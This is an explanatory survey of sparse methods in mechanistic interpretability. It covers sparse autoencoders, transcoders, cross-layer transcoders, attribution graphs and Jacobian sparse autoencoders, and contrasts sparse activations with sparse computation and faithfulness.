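# Sparse activations versus sparse computation in mechanistic interpretability

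## What can be sparse in an explanation of a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output, in enough detail that a person could follow and check each step. Large networks have billions of weights, too many for anyone to follow at once. Most current methods therefore split a network into many parts so that only a few matter on any one input, and researchers study those few.

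The methods differ in which number they keep small: active features, links between features, linear maps in use, or weights in use. A description can be sparse by one of these counts and dense by another. Sparsity of any kind does not show that the description matches what the network does, or that it helps anyone make a model safer.

### Layers, activations and weights

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at each token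 into a score for every possible next token.

Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers carry information between tokens. Each is made up of attention heads, which take information from the stream at one token and add it to the stream at another. MLP layers work on one token at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector that it adds to the stream. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues had much less success explaining MLP layers than attention layers, and most sparse methods have since concentrated on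 MLPs.

The entries of all these matrices are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers in the stream and in the neurons on a particular input. Decoding the activations shows what information is present at each point in the model, but it doesn't by itself show how the weights turned one layer's information into the next layer's.

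### Superposition

Neurons are poor parts to study because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "text in Spanish", and researchers commonly assume that the model represents each feature as a direction in activation space. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, so features share neurons.

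*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case of superposition, in which a network stores two features in one number. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the network stores only the difference $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\text{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$, as long as at most one feature is present. If both are present, $h$ is zero and both are lost. When each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in ten thousand, so rare features can share a number with few errors.

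Networks can learn arrangements like this during training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and varied how rare the features were. When the features were always present, a network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, a network represented four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, a readout along a neighbouring direction picks up a faint false signal.

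It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models. Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features at right angles each have their own neuron and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but, as Shi and colleagues point out, the directions still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They attribute this to the training loss. If a single on-off neuron has to help predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next, the average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3$, about 0.82, when it fires for one token and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that fires for two. They stopped trying to train models this way to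 have neurons that each respond to one feature, and turned to decomposing a model's activations after training.

### Why researchers count, and what the usual count misses

Researchers look for sparsity in explanations of neural networks for two separate reasons. The first is that the network's features may be rare. If they are, any activation vector is a sum of only a few feature directions, and it is often possible to recover a long vector with few nonzero entries from a much shorter one (compressed sensing). A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on this assumption. It is a network that rebuilds an activation vector from a few active latents, which are its learned units, and researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a feature. The second reason is that an explanation that names ten things is easier to understand than one that names ten thousand. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the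 average number of units active on one token.

L0 is a rough guide to simplicity. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats an SAE as a way to communicate activations in a short message, and finds that keeping the message short depends largely on keeping L0 low, although a lower L0 does not always mean a shorter message. One way the two can differ is through dictionary size. Identifying one latent out of 512 takes 9 bits, and identifying one out of 16,384 takes 14, so two dictionaries with the same L0 can need messages of different lengths, even before counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary itself.

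Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of increasing size. With 512 latents, one fired on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did: one mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384, many more did. This is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. L0 need not change, since the narrower latents can fire on different inputs.

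Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the narrow latents lie closer to the model's true features, which a small dictionary merges. The latent for decodable strings is decent evidence for this, because it tracks a real distinction that nobody had looked for. But the training objective can also produce splits by itself. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents got a better combined score for reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty strengths. A split latent may therefore reflect a real distinction in the model or be a by-product of the sparsity penalty, and measuring L0 doesn't show which.

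### Links, linear maps and weights

Sparse activations before and after a layer also don't determine how the layer connects them. Suppose a layer has two input features, $a$ and $b$, and two output features, $c$ and $d$. A copying layer computes $c = a$ and $d = b$. A mixing layer computes $c = a + b$ and $d = a - b$. On the input $a = 3$, $b = 1$, the copying layer gives 3 and 1, and the mixing layer gives 4 and 2. Both layers have two active input features and two active output features, so counting active features doesn't distinguish them. But explaining the copying layer takes two links between features, while explaining the mixing layer takes four.

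This hardly matters with two features. But with tens of thousands of latents on each side, a person can check an output that depends on five inputs and has little hope of checking one that depends on every active input. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) centres on the argument that ordinary SAEs, trained separately on a layer's input and output, can have sparse latents on both sides but dense links between them.

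The Jacobian is the standard way of making links countable. It is the matrix of derivatives saying how each output of a layer responds to a small change in each input. For a layer with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $y_i$, its entries are

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j},$$

and for the two layers above it comes to

$$J_{\text{copy}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{mix}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

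The nonzero entries of each layer's Jacobian are the links. Both layers are linear, so their Jacobians are the same on every input. With a ReLU, the Jacobian can change with the input. If $c = \text{ReLU}(a - 2b)$, then at $a = 3$, $b = 1$ the output responds to small changes in both inputs. At $a = 1$, $b = 1$ the ReLU is off and both derivatives are zero, even though raising $a$ to 3 would switch $c$ on. The Jacobian describes only small changes around one input, so it can miss a dependence that appears under a larger change. Farnik and colleagues accept it as a proxy because they found the map between their input and output latents to be close to linear.

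The number of links also depends on what one chooses to call a feature. In the mixing layer, replace $c$ and $d$ by $(c+d)/2$ and $(c-d)/2$. These equal $a$ and $b$, so four links become two, and the layer itself has not changed. A method that trains for sparse links is in large part a search for such a choice. (Counting active features would sometimes find it too: when only $a$ is present, $c$ and $d$ are both active, while only one of their replacements is. If $a$ and $b$ always appear together at unequal strengths, the activation count gives no hint.)

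In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues instead count active matrices. They were responding to a problem with transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active layers trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Their transcoders represented addition as a lookup table, with separate latents for individual sums such as 6 + 9 ending in 5, whereas other work suggested that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that one simple transformation can handle many sums. Their alternative, a mixture of linear transforms (MOLT), switches on a few matrices for each token, and a single matrix can act on many features at once. The copying and mixing layers are equally sparse by this count, since one matrix performs the whole computation in each.

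Parameter decomposition counts the weights in use. A model multiplies by all of its weights on every input, but part of a weight matrix has no effect on a given input if it reads from a direction in which the activations have no component, or if it feeds a ReLU that stays off. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each reading from one direction and writing to one direction, and looks for the smallest set that accounts for the output on a given input. At $a = 3$, $b = 1$, the copying and mixing layers again use the same number of subcomponents, two each. In the mixing layer, one subcomponent reads $a$ and adds it to both outputs, and the other reads $b$, adds it to $c$ and subtracts it from $d$.

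The October 2026 version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that a short list of the weights in use is a proxy for the real target, which is a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. There is still no general measure of how simple a single subcomponent's computation is.

### Faithful, simple and useful

A sparse description can also be false. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that readers are asked to treat with low confidence throughout, divides worries about sparse approximations into those about mechanistic faithfulness and those about simplicity. An approximation is mechanistically faithful if it computes its output by the same steps as the original, and simple if it lays those steps out in the cleanest way available. Two sorting programs can return identical lists by different algorithms, and an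 explanation of one is then untrue of the other. Lack of simplicity is a milder fault. If a model represents a quantity along a smooth curve and a dictionary covers the curve with many separate latents, the result is laborious to read, but one can still learn true things from it.

According to Olah, faithfulness became a pressing concern when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders in 2024. An SAE provides a basis for describing activations. That basis may be unhelpful because the model's computation looks tangled in it, but it will not misrepresent the activations as long as each latent stands for one thing and the latents together account for the activations. A transcoder instead models a computation, and it can closely match the original layer on its training data while using a different mechanism.

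The copying layer shows how. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ always have equal values in the training data. A substitute that computes $c = b$ and $d = a$ then makes no errors, and it is exactly as sparse as the original, by links as well as by active features. Every one of its links is wrong, and it will fail on the first input where $a$ and $b$ differ. Its Jacobian gives it away immediately: written out as lists, the two matrices are $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and the cosine similarity between them is zero. (Olah produced a related failure in a trained transcoder, using the absolute-value function.)

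There is a more general reason to look at Jacobians. One can write the same ReLU layer with many different sets of weights, for instance by reordering the neurons, or by doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights. The Jacobian comes out the same each time. On a given input it is a sum over the neurons that are on,

$$J(x) = \sum_{k\ \text{on}} w^{\text{out}}_k \left(w^{\text{in}}_k\right)^{\top},$$

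where $w^{\text{in}}_k$ and $w^{\text{out}}_k$ are the input and output weights of neuron $k$. Olah regards this as a natural standard form of the weights, one that also records which neurons were on together.

A transcoder has to predict the true output of its layer after a single nonlinear step, which constrains it much more tightly than matching the model's final answer would. But matching outputs is still a test of behaviour, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a test can only distinguish mechanisms that would have behaved differently. The paper allows for one partly independent check, in which researchers choose a latent in the transcoder, make the corresponding change in the original model, and observe the result. If the transcoder has the mechanism wrong, the effects it predicts will tend not to appear.

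Shi and colleagues place these kinds of evidence on a scale of six claims. The weakest is that the activations carry some statistical trace of a feature. Stronger claims are that a given kind of decoder can read the feature accurately, that a method has found the feature's actual direction, that a reconstruction can replace the activations without changing behaviour, and that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the expected route. The strongest is mechanistic faithfulness, which they define as correctly predicting the results of changes that the explanation was not fitted to. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same term for a different test, in which removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant weights must leave the output unchanged. Both tests are practical substitutes for Olah's "same steps", which nobody can verify directly in a large model.

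Usefulness for safety is a separate property. We call a method safety-useful if it helps people detect, predict or change a behaviour of concern better than simpler tools do. Outperforming simpler tools is the demanding part. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which has turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, recommends in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers start with prompting, steering (adding a vector to the activations to shift behaviour), probing (training a small classifier on the activations) and reading the model's written reasoning. They recommend designing new methods only once those have failed. By the standard of safety-usefulness, a crude probe that detects deception is better than a faithful map of a layer if the map doesn't help detect it. An unfaithful transcoder can also be safety-useful, as long as its inputs resemble its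 training data.

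## Sparse features and sparse replacement layers

SAEs and transcoders have different training targets, but both keep the number of active latents low without limiting the number of connections between latents.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes one activation vector $x$, such as the residual stream at one token, and processes it in two steps. The encoder computes one number for each latent, and an activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. There are usually many more latents than $x$ has entries. The decoder then adds up one direction for each latent that is still active, scaled by that latent's value:

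$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each latent $i$ thus has an encoder direction $e_i$ (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it contributes to the output. Training minimises a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

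The first term is the reconstruction error. The penalty $S(z)$ discourages activity in the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept in return for a sparser result.

Bricken and colleagues used ReLU for $\sigma$ and the sum of the latents' values, known as the L1 norm, for $S$. The L1 norm is easy to train on, but it penalises the size of the active latents as well as their number. Suppose one latent, with a decoder direction of length one, should ideally take the value $a$. The loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent comes out too small whenever it is active. With a flat penalty of $\lambda$ for any active latent, the best value is exactly $a$ when $a^2$ exceeds $\lambda$, and zero otherwise.

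Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train SAEs with this flat penalty in *Jumping Ahead*. Their activation function, JumpReLU, leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Ordinary gradient descent cannot adjust the threshold, because a tiny shift in it almost always changes nothing on any single input. The shift does change the average loss over many inputs, because some of them lie close to the threshold. The method estimates this average effect from the inputs within a narrow window around the threshold.

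Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the sparsity penalty. Their TopK function keeps the $k$ largest numbers and zeroes the rest, so L0 is fixed at $k$ and the loss is only the reconstruction error. JumpReLU can use more latents on a complicated token than on a simple one, but reaching a chosen L0 takes trial and error. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Large SAEs tend to waste capacity on dead latents, which never fire, and in some of their tests up to 90% of latents were dead. They started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained dead latents to predict the remaining error, which cut the share of dead latents to 7% in the largest SAE.

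All three losses favour dictionaries that reconstruct $x$ accurately from few latents, but none accounts for the layers that take $x$ as input, so the links between latents can be dense even when the latents are sparse. A good score can also be meaningless. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited latents and $k = 1$, which could give every possible activation vector its own latent. It would reconstruct perfectly with an L0 of one, but nobody would learn anything from it.

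### Predicting a layer's output

Suppose that researchers train one SAE on an MLP layer's input and another on its output, and want to know how input latent $i$ affects output latent $j$. If the layer uses ReLU, the effect of a small change in $z_i$ on the encoder's number for $j$ is

$$e_j^{\top} J(x)\, d_i = \sum_{k\ \text{on}} \left(e_j \cdot w^{\text{out}}_k\right)\left(w^{\text{in}}_k \cdot d_i\right),$$

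where the sum runs over the layer's active neurons. SAE directions typically involve a great many neurons, so the sum can have thousands of terms, and the set of terms changes from one input to the next.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use surnames to explain why this is a problem. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that an input latent for Polish surnames is important for activating some output latent. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would activate the same output latent, or whether the Polish latent fires in other sentences where the output latent doesn't. Averaging over many sentences shows what matters in general, but it doesn't show what mattered in any particular sentence.

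They turned to transcoders, which other researchers had proposed but not explored in detail. The architecture is that of an SAE, but it reads the MLP layer's input $x$ and has to produce the layer's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1, \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

An SAE trained on the layer's output $y$ reconstructs $y$ from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts $y$ from the layer's input $x$. Each transcoder latent therefore has an encoder direction in the input and a decoder direction in the output, and the analysis no longer uses the layer's original neurons.

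This makes links between layers easy to compute. An active latent $i$ in an early transcoder adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream. Latent $j$ in a later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with $e_j$. The contribution of $i$ to $j$ at the same token, before $j$'s activation function, is

$$\underbrace{z_i(x)}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{(d_i \cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}.$$

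If the dot product is 0.5 and latent $i$ has the value 4, the latent contributes 2. When latent $i$ is off, it contributes nothing, but the weight of 0.5 is the same on every input. Latents at earlier tokens contribute through attention heads, so the product also includes the head's fixed matrix and its attention weight on the earlier token. Dunefsky and colleagues take these attention weights as given.

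Researchers can use the fixed terms to study a latent without looking at any text. Multiplying a latent's encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary shows which tokens activate it most directly. For one first-layer latent in GPT-2 small, these included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues also tried to work out what later latents respond to while keeping the prompts hidden from themselves. One latent received input from a semicolon at the current token, and from an opening bracket, a surname and a year before it. They guessed that it fires on semicolons inside citations, and then found that the text that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because first-layer latents often stand for single tokens and so reveal much of the prompt, they also ruled out using first-layer activations in most of these studies.

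The fixed weights are harder to interpret in larger transcoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that when millions of latents share one residual stream, practically every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant proportion of even the largest one-millionth of positive weights joined latents that were never active on the same token. Such weights probably play no part in the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore still need data to tell which fixed weights matter, so transcoders give a less general, input-independent account than the formula seems to imply.

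### Skip connections and cross-layer latents

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear shortcut from the layer's input to its output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

An ordinary transcoder with only a few active latents can respond to small input changes in only a few directions, while the original layer can respond to changes in many more. The skip connection adds some of the missing responses. At the start of training, $W_2$ and $W_{\text{skip}}$ are zero and $b_2$ is the layer's average output, so the skip transcoder outputs that average for every input. Paulo and colleagues report that skip transcoders have lower error than ordinary transcoders and are no less readable.

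Some of this improvement comes from computation that L0 doesn't measure. $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a dense matrix that acts on every token, and the sparsity limit doesn't apply to it. Any computation that moves into it is no longer included in the count of active latents, but is no easier to understand. Paulo and colleagues left the interpretation of the skip matrix to future work.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) addresses a different problem, which is that models often repeat the same step over several layers. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so information fades in relative terms unless later layers amplify it. If each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature then appears as a chain of similar latents. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, a latent reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With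 $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the output of its MLP,

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

The prediction for layer 10 uses latents from layers 1 to 10, so all the layers have to train together on a joint loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^{\ell}_i\right).$$

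Here $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ is all of latent $i$'s decoder vectors joined end to end. The penalty includes its norm because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing any output, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. The tanh function rises almost linearly from zero and levels off at one, so a strongly active latent adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strong it is. This makes the penalty roughly proportional to the number of active latents.

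Joining the decoder vectors also keeps the sparsity penalty small when one latent writes to many layers. A latent that writes equally large vectors to nine layers has a joined decoder only three times as long as that of a latent that writes to one, and tanh further reduces the difference in penalty. Nine separate latents could incur nine times the penalty of one. Merging repeated steps into one latent therefore lowers the loss, but this can also lead a CLT to skip steps that the model really takes. In the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with one transcoder per layer.

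CLTs need a lot of compute because a CLT for a model with $L$ layers has $L$ encoders and $L(L+1)/2$ decoders, which is 666 decoders for 36 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,844 hours on one H100 processor.

In November 2026, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues released a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with their paper *Cross-Layer TopK*. They rank the latents of all layers together and keep the top 360 for each token, instead of using JumpReLU. When every layer had to use ten latents, the error in the middle layers exceeded 40% of the variance in the MLP output. With pooled ranking, most of the middle layers use 12 to 14 latents and the last layer uses fewer than one on average. The average error is still about 27%, compared with 32% for a JumpReLU version that had more active latents.

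### Building an attribution graph

Researchers can replace every MLP output with a CLT's predictions and run the result as a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues did this with an 18-layer research model. With their largest CLT, the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next token in about 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that the model was small and the texts short, and that agreement on the top token doesn't show how much the other probabilities changed. The two models diverge partly because errors build up. A CLT trains on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model, later layers receive a residual stream that earlier errors have distorted.

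A model whose answers differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining individual answers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original and record how much each attention head attends to each token, the factors by which the model rescales the stream before each layer (normalisation), and the difference between each true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. They then hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, and add the differences back in as constants.

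The local model's activations and outputs now match the original's exactly. This match is not evidence that the CLT is accurate, because a prediction plus its own error always equals the true value. A CLT that predicted zero everywhere would match just as well. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds only on the given prompt, because the errors are specific to it.

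With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own activation functions, and researchers can draw the computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate output tokens, and an error node for each layer and token. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^{\top} J_{\ell}\, d^{\,\ell}_s,$$

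where $d^{\,\ell}_s$ is what $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $J_{\ell}$ is the fixed linear map that carries it to $t$ along the residual stream and through the attention heads. With one transcoder per layer, as in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the sum has a single term. The edges into a latent add up to the number that goes into its activation function, so the graph fully accounts for why the latent fired in the local model.

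For example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, latents for the word "Digital" feed latents that promote an acronym with D in the right place. Similar paths start from "Analytics" and "Group", and all three lead to latents that promote "DAG".

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Across 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues could trace an average of 62% of the influence on the output back to the prompt through latents alone. The other 38% began at error nodes.

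Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph can't explain why the model attends to particular words. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. They found many cases like this, where the important step is in the attention and the graph is close to useless.

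### Between sparse activations and sparse computation

Shi and colleagues classify transcoders as "functional replacement" methods, which they place between dictionaries that describe activations and methods that split the weights. Transcoders are intermediate because their error term concerns computation, comparing the layer's output with the substitute's, but their sparsity penalty is the same as an SAE's. That penalty does not depend on how many earlier latents feed a later one.

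The graphs suggest that having few active latents is not enough to keep the number of edges small. Ameisen and colleagues had on the order of a hundred active latents per token, but even short prompts could produce millions of edges. They prune the graphs heavily, removing about nine in ten nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and they group related latents by hand before they can interpret it. Much of the sparsity in a published diagram therefore comes from pruning and grouping after training.

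Counting active latents also misses latents that matter because they are inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, latents for known people suppress "can't answer" latents. Explaining why the model answers a question requires knowing that a "can't answer" latent would otherwise have fired, but a graph of active latents omits that latent. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

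Linear links between latents give transcoders an advantage over SAEs. Two transcoder latents are connected by a single weight, or by a sum of weights once attention is fixed, whereas two SAE latents on either side of an MLP are separated by thousands of neurons, each of which may switch on or off. Researchers can trace the contributions between transcoder latents backwards, check that they add up, and then change a latent in the original model to test what the resulting graph predicts.

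The drawback is that the transcoder has a different form from the layer it replaces. The original layer has a modest number of neurons and uses many of them at once, while the transcoder has far more units and uses few, and training compares only their outputs. Even if the outputs match well at one layer, the whole model's predictions may change. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders had reconstruction errors in the same range as sparsified versions of the original neurons, but altered the model's predictions substantially more.

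Addition shows how the form of the replacement layer can shape the explanation. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found two main groups of paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group tracks the rough size of the sum. The other handles the last digit and includes lookup-table latents that fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These latents feed others that represent sums ending in 5.

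There is a mathematical reason for a step like this. The number that goes into a latent's activation function is a sum of separate contributions from the two operands, $p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + \text{constant}$, and therefore

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

A latent for "the sum is 5" should fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side large. At least one term on the right must then be large too, so the latent also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A single latent therefore can't detect a sum in one step, but it can detect one pair of digits. For instance, with $u(6) = v(9) = 1$ and a constant of $-1.5$, it fires only when both digits are present.

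The same constraint applies to the model's own neurons, but a layer can meet it without a table by using many neurons that each respond to a broad range of numbers. Later layers can then read the answer from the combination. The transcoder's penalty discourages this solution because many units are active at once. A table has about a hundred entries for the last digits, but only one is active at a time, so the penalty applies only to that one. A transcoder could therefore end up with a lookup table whether or not the model uses one. This worry led Lindsey and colleagues to try linear maps instead.

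Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing latents in the original model. With attention fixed, the links between latents are fixed weights, so changing one latent is almost certain to affect those it links to directly. Only the effects further along test the graph. Suppressing the latents for a final 6 left the size of the sum mostly intact but changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest.

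These results are good evidence that the model works out the last digit separately from the size of the sum, but they don't show that it uses a table to do so. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that models represent numbers partly by their remainders on division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that models add by rotating through these remainders like the hands of a clock. A clock that tracks remainders on division by 10 would also handle the last digit separately, so the suppression experiments fit either account.

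## Sparse links and sparse linear maps

Penalising active latents leaves the links between them unconstrained, and it can favour a lookup table over a single transformation. Researchers have tried to fix both problems by changing what they penalise. Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs) and sparsely connected transcoders keep the number of links small, while mixtures of linear transforms keep the number of active matrices small.

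### Penalising the Jacobian

A JSAE is a pair of SAEs around one MLP layer, trained together. One SAE reconstructs the layer's input $x$ and the other reconstructs its output $y$, each from $k$ active latents. Farnik and colleagues describe how the input latents determine the output latents with the function

$$f_s = \text{enc}_y \circ \text{MLP} \circ \text{dec}_x \circ \text{TopK}.$$

From right to left, it keeps the $k$ largest input latents, decodes them into an activation vector, runs the model's MLP layer on that vector, and encodes the result as output latents. The MLP layer's weights stay fixed, so training changes only the two SAEs.

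The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to the absolute values of all the entries in the Jacobian of $f_s$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial z^{y}_i}{\partial z^{x}_j},$$

where $z^x$ and $z^y$ are the input and output latents. TopK already fixes the number of active latents, so the loss needs no penalty on activity. With $\lambda = 0$ it trains two ordinary SAEs independently.

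The mixing layer, with $c = a + b$ and $d = a - b$, shows why the penalty uses absolute values. Its four links each have strength 1, so the penalty is proportional to their sum, 4. Suppose the output SAE instead learns the two directions in which $a$ and $b$ move the output. Farnik and colleagues fix every decoder direction at length one, so the new latents have the values $\sqrt{2}\,a$ and $\sqrt{2}\,b$. Only two links remain, each of strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a sum of about 2.8. The squares add up to 4 in both cases, so a penalty on squares would not favour the simpler description. Fixing the decoder length also prevents training from lowering the penalty just by rescaling the output latents. The decoder norm in a CLT's penalty serves the same purpose.

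Computing the full Jacobian is impractical. With 32,000 latents on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, or a trillion for a batch of a thousand tokens. But only $k$ latents are active on each side. An inactive output latent does not respond to small changes, and the TopK step at the start of $f_s$ sets the derivative for every inactive input latent to zero, so the Jacobian has at most $k \times k$ nonzero entries, or 1,024 when $k = 32$. The TopK step is there only to remove these derivatives. It leaves the value of $f_s$ unchanged because the input SAE has already selected its $k$ latents. With the derivatives removed, the penalty does not measure what would happen if an inactive latent switched on.

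Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for the remaining entries:

$$J_{\text{active}} = \left(W^{\text{enc}}_{y} W_2\right)\,\text{diag}\!\left(\phi'(h)\right)\,\left(W_1 W^{\text{dec}}_{x}\right).$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the MLP layer's two matrices, $h$ is the vector of inputs to its neurons, and $\phi'$ is the slope of its activation function. The encoder and decoder matrices contain only the rows and columns of active latents. The formula takes three matrix multiplications, whereas automatic differentiation would need about $k$ backward passes through the layer.

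Training a JSAE pair on 100 million tokens from Pythia-70m, a small open model, took 72 minutes, while training one ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take 66 minutes, so most of the extra time comes from training a second SAE, and the Jacobian penalty adds less than a tenth to the time for two. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) recommends the same two shortcuts, restricting the Jacobian to active latents and using exact formulas, for penalising dependencies in large models in general.

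In Pythia-410m with $\lambda = 0.5$, Farnik and colleagues got much sparser Jacobians with only slightly worse reconstruction. As they raised $\lambda$ further, reconstruction got worse, almost entirely in the output SAE, and they did not explain why.

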